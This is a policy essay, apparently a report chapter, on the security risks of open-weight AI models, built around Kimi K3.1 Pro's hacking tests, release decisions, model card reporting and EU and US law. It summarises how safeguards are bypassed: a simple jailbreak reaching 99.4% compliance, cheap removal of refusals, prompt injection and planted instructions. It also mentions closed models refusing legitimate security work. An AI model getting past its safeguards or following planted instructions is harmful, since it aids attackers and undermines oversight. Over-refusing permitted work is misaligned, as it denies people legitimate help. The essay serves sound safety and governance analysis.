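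The first stage is most valuable if outsiders use it to test the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still decide to withhold the weights. They found the model much less capable at hacking than the leading closed models.

A hosted stage can't reveal everything, because serious attackers know that the developer may be watching and can wait for the weights. Monitoring is more likely to catch casual misuse and unexpected failures.

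If a developer publishes a content filter alongside the weights, companies that deploy the model can use it to block some harmful requests from their customers. The filter also gives a company with no safety team a reasonable starting point. But it won't stop someone who runs the model privately, so the developer should count it as help for deployers and leave it out when estimating what an attacker could do.

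### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next release shows how several of these protections worked in practice. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. The company offered it through its own services in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face.

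As post-training continued, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot attributed some of the skill to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and some to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed security data from both stages but kept general programming tasks.

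Moonshot's approach was much less drastic than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed the subject from the data before training their models. Moonshot added training to Kimi K3, so any security knowledge from its earlier training was presumably still in the weights.

Moonshot measured the effect of removing the data on an unpublished test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as Node.js and the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. A version trained with that data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%.

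The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Even that may overstate what the test proves, because it may have been very small. If each score is the share of one set of tasks that the model solved, the number of tasks must be a multiple of 21 for any set smaller than about 220. With 21 tasks, the four scores would be 19, 17, 7 and 18, and the whole effect of the removal would be two tasks. Treating the two versions' results as independent samples gives a reduction of

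$$0.095 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.905\times0.095}{21}+\frac{0.810\times0.190}{21}} = 0.095 \pm 0.210$$

which is compatible with anything from an 11-point rise to a 30-point fall. With 210 tasks, the margin would be less than seven points and the reduction would be fairly clear. Readers need to know the number of tasks to tell whether the protection worked at all.

Moonshot deserves credit for making the comparison, which Maier calls rare. Few developers give outsiders any way to judge what their data filtering achieved. But the comparison covers only the released model and doesn't measure how quickly an attacker could train the missing skill back in.

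On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Mythos 5 is a restricted-access Anthropic model from June 2026. Faisal (2026) details the three ranges in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

| Range | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
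|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small network with antivirus and basic hardening | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network, with no login and only a vulnerable website to attack | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | A network with no known way in | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

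AISI concluded that the models performed comparably on all three, and called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. There were too few attempts to rank the two models. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 11% to 60%, and two in ten with 6% to 51%.

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. To test Mythos 5, AISI needed the safeguards switched off. Although the two models showed equal ability in the laboratory, an ordinary criminal would therefore find K3.1 Pro far easier to use.

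Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. If those cost about the same, each success costs about $140 on the easier range, where three in ten attempts succeed, and about $420 on the harder one, where one in ten does. Both amounts are far less than the cost of hiring a skilled hacker.

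As in the earlier test of Kimi K3, the ranges had no active defenders, and the two that K3.1 Pro finished contained a planted route to the target. AISI cautions that success on them does not mean a model could break into a well-defended network. Its tests also didn't cover exploit development, the skill that Moonshot had measured, so they can't be used to check the 81.0% figure. They do show that the model still has a lot of practical hacking ability despite its trimmed training data.

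The refusals were no harder to bypass in other subjects. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused almost every direct harmful request but helped with up to 99.4% of them under a simple attack. Moonshot had set a deadline to release the weights 12 days after the launch. The paper came out on 9 November and AISI's results a month later, both after the release and too late to affect Moonshot's decision.

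### The gap between open and closed models

AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In its mid-2026 analysis, AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with one released five months earlier. Both gaps were shorter than those it measured in 2025.

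At the time, AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made in spring 2026. K3.1 Pro has now reached a similar level on the new ranges, about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The gap therefore shrank until the middle of 2026 and has been fairly steady since, but open models now have a higher level of ability when they catch up.

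The size of the gap also depends on the skill tested. In July, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, few of them would have contained advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests.

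If that is right, closed developers' filters had accidentally screened K3's training data too. The effect didn't last long. By October, Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many exploit tasks as K3, even though the company had deliberately removed security data.

K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models of December 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027, so defenders can see in advance what capabilities attackers will be able to download.

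### The dispute over release

The usual argument for releasing a powerful model is that it adds little to existing risk. Moonshot made a version of this argument for K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also said the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

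The baseline for a release decision should be what attackers can already use. Most of them can't use Mythos 5 freely, since Anthropic controls who gets it and monitors what they do. In June, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it. A closed model that refuses or reports an attacker is a poor substitute for one running on the attacker's own computer.

The evidence is mixed on whether K3.1 Pro gave attackers more than the open models they already had. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher on Moonshot's exploit test, which suggests that the release added little to exploit capability. But K3.1 Pro was the first open model at its level on AISI's ranges, so it probably added something. Moonshot's rule also doesn't limit capability. A company could follow it and still release a model with any skill, however dangerous, a few months after a closed developer had built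 one. Wallace's team raised a related worry with gpt-oss, that many small increases can add up to a large one.

The other main argument for release is that it helps defenders. Moonshot says open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A hospital or bank may be unable to send its code to an outside company, and closed models often refuse legitimate security work, as they did in the *CyberDualEval* tests.

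Attackers receive open weights on the same day as defenders. They need only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch and get everyone to install it. An organization that has never reviewed its old software may also lack the staff to fix the flaws a model finds. Defenders would gain more if the developer gave them hosted access before releasing the weights, though this favours those the developer knows and trusts. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software could easily miss out.

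People who oppose release are most concerned that it can't be undone. The gap of only a few months makes this worse because it may not give organizations enough time to prepare.

Supporters can reply that holding back one model achieves little if a rival will soon publish something similar. Suppose another developer would release an equally capable open model $T$ months later. The net effect of releasing now is then roughly

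$$T\,\big[(b_1-b_0)-(h_1-h_0)\big]$$

where $b_1$ and $h_1$ are the monthly benefit and harm with the model available, and $b_0$ and $h_0$ are the same without it. A short wait for the rival makes $T$ small, which limits the harm from releasing now. It limits the benefit by exactly as much. So "someone else will release it anyway" can make a bad release less important, but it can't turn it into a good one. The reply is also weaker for the strongest open model of its day, whose rivals may be further away and may build on its published weights.

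The irreversibility of a release is a better argument for waiting than for a permanent ban. Let $q$ be the probability that another month of testing would show the model to be too dangerous, $L$ the extra harm from having released it, and $B$ the benefit lost by waiting. The delay is worth it if $qL>B$. If $B$ is $10 million and $L$ is $1 billion, the delay breaks even when $q$ is 1%. Nobody knows these values well for a real model, but the example shows why a short delay can be sensible even when the developer thinks the release will probably be fine.

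The case for a longer hosted stage looks strong for K3.1 Pro. AISI tested the model through Moonshot's hosted service, so it didn't need the weights. Moonshot might still have released the model after seeing the results, but it would have known that the model could carry out a complete attack on a small hardened network.

### Steps for a developer

1. Before pretraining, decide which knowledge the open model should do without. Developers can't add this protection cheaply later. Train a pair of small models first, one with the filter and one without, to find out whether the filter removes the intended skill and what else it damages.

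2. Keep an unfiltered version of the final model in secure storage for comparison, if the budget allows. Use enough test tasks to detect the reduction that matters. A test with 21 tasks could easily miss a fall of ten percentage points.

3. Attack the protected model. Put the removed information in its prompt, give it a search tool and try to train the missing skill back in, as part of the worst-case test described earlier. Vary the training settings, because a defence that survives a single recipe may fail against the next.

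4. Offer the model as a hosted service and give outside testers access with the developer's own filters turned off. Make the release of the weights depend on their results, and avoid announcing a date that leaves them too little time.

5. Judge the model's total capability before its added risk. If it crosses the danger threshold, keep the weights private, even if a similar open model exists. If it is below the threshold but clearly ahead of other open models, delay the release while defenders use the hosted version, or publish a less capable model.

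6. Check the law in each country involved. In October 2026, for instance, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Then publish the weights with a filter that is on by default in the developer's own software.

### Steps for a deployer

1. Treat attackers' access to published models as settled. A company that declines to install K3.1 Pro doesn't stop anyone from using the model against it. It still needs to patch its systems, limit accounts and watch its network, and the growing ability of open models makes this more urgent.

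2. Choose a model that does the job without a lot of dangerous skill to spare. A hospital that wants summaries of discharge letters gains nothing from a model that can write browser exploits, and takes on extra risk if someone hijacks it.

3. Compare self-hosting with a closed service on the company's real tasks. The better choice depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the company has staff who can run its own filters and monitoring.

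4. Add filters for users' requests and the model's answers, and set the permissions and confirmations that limit prompt injection. Test the complete system with these turned on, including how often it blocks legitimate work. Staff may switch off a filter that gets in their way every day.

5. Decide in advance what would make the company stop using the model, such as a newly published attack that its filters don't catch. It should keep a tested alternative ready, so that shutting down its copy won't bring its work to a halt.

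## Writing the remaining risks into the model card

Deployers can't plan for risks they don't know about. They usually start with the developer's documentation, which for an open-weight model is mostly the model card.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model. They were mainly worried about models that work worse for some groups of people than for others. Their two example cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. None of their nine suggested headings covers security, which was reasonable for a smile detector because it poses no risk to computer networks. They didn't consider the list complete, and it already included the model's version and an address for questions, which a security warning also needs.

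### What surveys of model cards find

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found cards for 498 models, safety-specific fields for 376, and documentation that touched on information security for 288.

That last number is too high. Chae and colleagues counted a model if its documentation contained at least one word from a list, and the list for information security includes "capabilities", "availability" and "integrity". A card that praised a model's coding capabilities would qualify, as would Microsoft's warning about unspecified "security considerations". The researchers also found that many safety sections relied on general disclaimers, with no account of what the developer had tested or how the model had failed.

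Two other studies support this. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned safety evaluation, but few described it in depth. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable lists of the components and dependencies of about 98,000 models. The field for a safety risk assessment was filled in for only 9.76% of them. That figure is probably too low, because the software that compiled the lists evidently missed a lot of text. It left the field for intended use empty for every model, although many cards describe intended uses.

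Less popular models often have no card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found cards for only 66% of about three million models on Hugging Face, even counting cards with almost no content.

### What developers report in practice

Microsoft's card for MAI-DS-R1 is better than most because it includes a table of harmful answers by category. Its only specific statement about attacks is that the model may "be vulnerable to adversarial prompts". It doesn't mention prompt injection or that people who hold the weights can remove the model's refusals.

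The card's summary also gets one result backwards. It says that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples", but the table above it shows that the model answered 99.3% of the prompts on previously blocked topics. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the retraining had failed. The opening paragraph has a similar slip, describing an aim "to remove and improve its harm protections".

Microsoft's Hugging Face version of the card repeats the mistake about blocked samples, which is harder to catch there because charts replace the tables. It also omits the section on Azure's default content filter and includes no warning that the downloaded weights lack one. People who download the weights therefore get less protection than Azure's customers and less precise information about the risks.

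Microsoft's newer *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains less information and refers readers to a technical paper for safety evaluations. Six of its headings, including the acceptable use policy, contain only a statement that the provider has not supplied the information, even though Microsoft developed the model and is itself the provider. An explicit gap is still better than a missing heading, because the reader knows what to ask for.

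Outside testers can fill some of the gaps. CAISI notes that GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, reported coding results but none for safeguards, agent security or hacking ability. CAISI's own report is a good example of how to describe a configuration. It explains that the testers ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version to users. They also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check their setup. They left the model's trained refusals in place and warned that a hosted version might behave differently.

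OpenAI went further with gpt-oss and reported what happened when its staff retrained the model to be harmful. It also called the document a "model card" instead of a "system card", the term it uses for its closed models, because other organizations would build the systems around gpt-oss and decide how to keep them safe. The name makes it clear to deployers that they are responsible for part of the safety work.

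Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta found the model no more dangerous than three other open models and rated its risk as moderate. In one set of 40 hacking challenges, the model solved 10, while the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta also reported that each model had ten attempts per challenge.

But Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore such tests later. The assumption is weak, because a malicious user can download a model that an expert has already modified. Meta also noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a challenge in general terms without attempting it, and thought safety training might be the reason. If so, retraining could raise the scores. Still, Meta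 stated the assumption and the omission clearly enough that a reader who disagrees knows which test to run, unlike a reader of MAI-DS-R1's card.

### A form for each risk

Chae and colleagues propose a much longer safety card, on which developers report which other models influenced the training, whether they tested safety again after each change, and how much effort it took to bypass the safeguards. This information is useful, particularly the first item, because a model can pick up weaknesses from a model whose answers it learned from. However, the template makes quantitative safety benchmarks optional, and several security items are only checkboxes. For example, a model that resists half of role-play jailbreaks and one that resists nearly all of them could both get a tick for resisting them.

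A shorter form can require the numbers. The developer fills in one for each risk.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Attacker and access | Who the attacker is, and whether they can send prompts, plant text or change the weights |
| Configuration | Exact version and file hash, compression, reasoning on or off, tools, filters |
| Method and effort | Attacks used, attempts per case, time, money and the testers' skill |
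| Result | Successes, number of cases, 95% interval and how the testers judged success |
| Not tested | Attacks, languages, tools and settings that the test left out |
| Inherited risks | Known weaknesses of the base model and of any model that supplied training data |
| Who must act | What the developer has done and what the deployer still has to do |
| Date and contact | Date of the test, date of the last review and an address for security reports |

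The effort field matters more than it may seem to. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be

$$p = 1-(1-0.5)^{1/10} \approx 0.067$$

so a developer could truthfully report either 7% or 50% for the same model.

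Each form also needs a way for readers to check the judging. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models offers a good one, asking developers to give regulators at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random examples are more informative than hand-picked ones, which may show only the model's best behaviour. In a public card, the developer can remove dangerous details from the examples and say so.

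The form should distinguish between "not reported", "not tested" and "not applicable". A developer knows whether it ran a test, so it can write "not tested". An outsider filling in the form from published documents usually can't tell, and has to write "not reported".

### MAI-DS-R1 as an example

Here is the form for four of MAI-DS-R1's risks, filled in from published figures.

| | Harmful requests | Prompt injection | Changed weights | Insecure code |
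|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker and access** | User who types prompts | Outsider who writes text the model reads | Anyone who downloads the weights | None needed |
| **Configuration** | Azure filter on or off: not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Method and effort** | 320 HarmBench requests; attempts per request not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
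| **Result** | 67 harmful answers (21%, interval 17% to 26%); 43 harmful traces (13%, interval 10% to 18%) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Not tested** | Jailbreaks, long conversations and repeated attempts: not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Inherited risks** | All 50 public jailbreaks in one test worked on DeepSeek-R1 | Agents running R1-0528, a later version of R1, were 12 times as likely as US models to follow planted instructions | DeepSeek conceded that fine-tuning could compromise R1's protections | R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases with one politically sensitive detail, up from 19% |
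| **Who must act** | Deployer: filter prompts, traces and answers | Deployer: limit permissions and test the whole agent | Microsoft: test a modified copy | Microsoft: repeat the test on this model; deployer: review its code |

The date and contact are the same for all four. The Azure card lists June 2025 as its last update and has no address for security reports.

Most of the table's cells are marked "not reported", and these are its most useful entries. A company that wants to summarize incoming email with MAI-DS-R1 can see from them that no result has been published for the main risk of that use. It can then run the test itself or ask Microsoft for a result. It can start with the inherited risks, although these are not results for MAI-DS-R1 itself.

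Microsoft couldn't have included everything in the table when it released the model in April 2025. The jailbreak test of DeepSeek-R1 was already public, but the results on planted instructions and insecure code came out later that year.

With this information, Microsoft could replace its one-sentence warning with a more useful one:

> After safety training, MAI-DS-R1 gave harmful answers to 21% of direct harmful requests, roughly half the rate before training. Microsoft has published no results for jailbreaks, prompt injection or modified copies.

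A short paragraph below it could tell deployers what to do:

> Tests of DeepSeek-R1 found that public jailbreaks worked and that some political terms made its code less secure. We assume MAI-DS-R1 has the same weaknesses until tests show otherwise. Anyone with the weights can remove its refusals. If you run the downloaded weights, you have to supply your own filters and monitoring. We recommend testing the complete system before you connect the model to email, payments or private files. You can report security problems to [address]. This card was last reviewed on [date].

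The wording is "Microsoft has published no results" because the company may have run tests that it didn't release. If it did, it should add the results. Otherwise, it can state that it ran no tests.

The card needs these warnings even if it also has rules on use. Microsoft's card prohibits malicious use, but the model's MIT licence places no limits on use. Chae and colleagues argue that such rules conflict with permissive licences and may be unenforceable. A custom licence would fix the conflict and might give a developer grounds to act against a careless company. It would do little about an anonymous criminal with a private copy, so a developer shouldn't list its use policy as a security protection.

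### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the AI Act's documentation duties. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical records for regulators, including evaluation results, and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

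A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to meet the first two of these duties if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and share the model and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must do so without monetisation. The exemption removes the duties most relevant to security and keeps the ones about copyright and training data.

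It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission can also designate smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1 is probably below the line. Using the rough rule of six operations per active weight per token, its pretraining took about

$$6 \times (3.7\times10^{10}) \times (1.48\times10^{13}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$$

operations, or a third of the threshold. Later training would have had to triple the total to reach it.

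Microsoft's position is even clearer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, that would mean training on about 4.9 trillion tokens. Microsoft used about 460,000 examples, so each would have had to be more than ten million tokens long, but the model can handle only 128,000 at once. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that if the original compute is unknown, a much lower threshold of a third of $10^{23}$ operations applies to models without systemic risk. Even that would have required about 326,000 tokens per example in a single pass through the data.

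So EU law almost certainly doesn't require Microsoft to describe MAI-DS-R1's security risks in its model card. This is a weakness in the compute test, because the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification changes the risk. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost about $1,200, far less than a third of the cost of training such a model.

| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Effect on open-weight models |
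|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Usually those whose models took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train | Technical records, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, training-data summary | Those that qualify as open source are exempt from the first two |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Those whose models exceed $10^{25}$ operations, or that the Commission designates | All of the above, plus risk assessment, adversarial testing, cybersecurity and incident reports | No exemption |
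| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above $10^{26}$ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks; incident reports | Most are below the compute threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework; incident reports | Smaller developers are outside the law |

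Chae and colleagues write that California's SB 53 leaves out most open-weight models, because only a few known models, all closed, had passed the compute threshold or seemed likely to. DeepSeek-R1's pretraining used about one-thirtieth of the threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. These laws will matter more to open-weight developers as their models grow, but they do little about the many derivatives that small companies and individuals publish.

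Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the part on documentation. Companies that sign the code agree to publish a contact address and answer requests from companies building on the model, normally within 14 days. They also agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Developers that qualify for the open-source exemption don't have to do any of this, though they could easily do the same.

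The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with systemic risk, including open-weight ones, and is much closer to the form above. Developers have to describe how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they got the best performance out of the model, and how the risks with safeguards in place compare with those of the model at full ability. They send this report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary, so a deployer may see much less than the regulator does.

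The independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models. If the Commission raises the threshold, fewer open-weight models will face these duties.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Those that released a model before 2 August 2025, as DeepSeek did with R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

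So far, few model cards mention the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face and found 1,394 that clearly referred to it. Of these, 1,129 mostly stated that the publisher complied or that somebody else was responsible, usually without explaining how. One publisher claimed that the Act didn't cover its model because the training used too little computing. It attributed the $10^{23}$ figure to the Act, but the figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

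The researchers suspect that some developers also rely on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions. A model whose weights are on Hugging Face still doesn't qualify if it has no licence or no information about its use, and a third of the models on the site have no model card.

### Objections to disclosure

One reasonable worry developers have about publishing all this is that the details could help attackers. A working jailbreak or a backdoor's trigger phrase certainly could, so neither belongs in a model card. The success rate, the number of attempts and the general type of attack are much less useful to attackers, who can download the model and measure them privately. Deployers are less likely to have the time or skill to do that, so they lose more when the developer withholds this information.

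One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly promises to publish evaluation results "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. The promise to protect commercial information could become an excuse to withhold anything embarrassing. A developer that leaves out a result should at least say what kind of test it was and who outside the company has seen the details.

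Briefly delaying publication can also make sense. If a new attack gets past a filter that many companies use, they need time to change the filter before the details of the attack become public. But there is little point in waiting for a repair to weights that people have already downloaded. The developer should set a publication date when the delay starts.

Others worry that precise numbers will reassure people too much, and this does happen. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, but attacks written for the model did. A card that reported only the 0% would hide this. Even an accurately reported 0% can mislead when the test is small. This is a good reason to report the strongest attack first and list the untested risks next to the result. A vague warning doesn't solve the problem, since readers can interpret it as reassuringly as they like.

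Too much detail can also hide what matters. Chae and colleagues discuss legal research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people, but they respond that people who build on models are more expert than ordinary consumers. That is only partly true, because anyone can download a model, and many users will never read an eight-part safety card. A two- or three-sentence warning at the top, with the forms below it, would serve both experts and other users.

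Another objection is that if Microsoft publishes a 21% failure rate and a competitor publishes nothing, customers may choose the competitor. The evidence on this is thin. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, but it didn't show how people react to bad news in them. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, popularity had almost no relationship with how much safety language the documentation contained. That gives no sign that discussing risks makes a model less popular, but all 500 models were already popular, and counting words doesn't distinguish an admission of failure from a claim of success.

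Buyers can remove much of the penalty for disclosure by not assuming that an unreported risk is absent. A company choosing between the two models could ask the developer that reported no result to run the same test, or run it on both models itself. Outside evaluators also help, because a developer gains less by withholding a result that CAISI is likely to publish anyway. Regulators can avoid punishing honesty by not treating a report as proof of fault. The EU code, for example, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

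The hardest objection to answer is that the card may never reach the people who need it. The original warnings can disappear as one person compresses the model and another merges it with a second one, which Chae and colleagues call documentation decay. A new version can also keep a card that is no longer true. The malware disguised as OpenAI's Privacy Filter came with a nearly exact copy of the genuine card. An honest developer can cause a milder form of this problem by fine-tuning a model and leaving the old safety scores in place.

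Linking each result to a file hash would show when a card doesn't match its file. Publishers of derivatives should link to the original card, list their changes and mark every old safety result as "not retested" until they repeat the test. Model hubs could make this easier. Hugging Face cards already begin with a machine-readable block, and Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms automatically carry forward details of a model's origins and let developers sign their cards cryptographically. Someone could still deliberately remove the information, but a missing or unsigned card would then be a reason to avoid the file.

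### Updating the card when the weights can't change

A developer can still correct a model card after it can no longer change the released weights. MAI-DS-R1's card needs at least three changes. The summary should include the model's 99.3% answer rate on prompts about blocked topics. The section on risks should mention the insecure code that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1's output, and whether Microsoft has checked MAI-DS-R1 for the same problem. That section should also include CAISI's results on planted instructions and note that they come from a later version of R1.

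Open-weight developers can use the EU code's sensible list of reasons to update a risk report, even when the law doesn't apply to them. The reasons include serious incidents involving the model or a similar one, better testing methods, and changes in how people use the model. New tools also count, since a company that builds an agent around an older model may face risks that the original tests didn't cover.

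Some updates will be needed because attacks have changed, even though the model hasn't. If a new method removes refusals for $50 when the old one cost $1,200, the card's estimate of the attacker's effort will be wrong. The developer should add the new figure with its date and keep the old one, so that readers can see how the risk has grown. Under the code, each update should include a version number, a date and a list of changes.

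The code also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions. A similar schedule would suit widely used open-weight models. If nothing has changed, the developer only needs to add a new review date. Without one, a reader who sees "June 2025" can't tell whether the developer has found no new problems since then or stopped looking.

People who already have the weights may never look at the card again, so the developer needs a way to reach them, such as a mailing list or a public feed of security notices, and should link to it near the download button. Each notice should name the affected versions, explain what an attacker could do and recommend a precaution that doesn't require new weights. For the insecure code, that might be a security review of everything the model has written for certain customers. For a new prompt injection attack,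 it might be turning off the agent's access to email until the company has tested its filters.

Sometimes the best advice will be to stop using the model. The developer can then mark it as withdrawn and recommend a replacement, but it should leave the old card online. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a notice that the developer of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 had deprecated them, partly to prepare for the AI Act. If a developer responds to a security problem by deleting a model's whole page, people who still have downloaded copies can no longer find the warning there.

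The EU code gives developers of systemic-risk models five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, or two days if the breach caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. An open-weight developer usually has no record of the attacker's conversations, so it depends on victims, investigators or hosting companies to learn that its model was involved. The form should therefore include the contact address, and someone has to read the messages for as long as people are likely to use the model.
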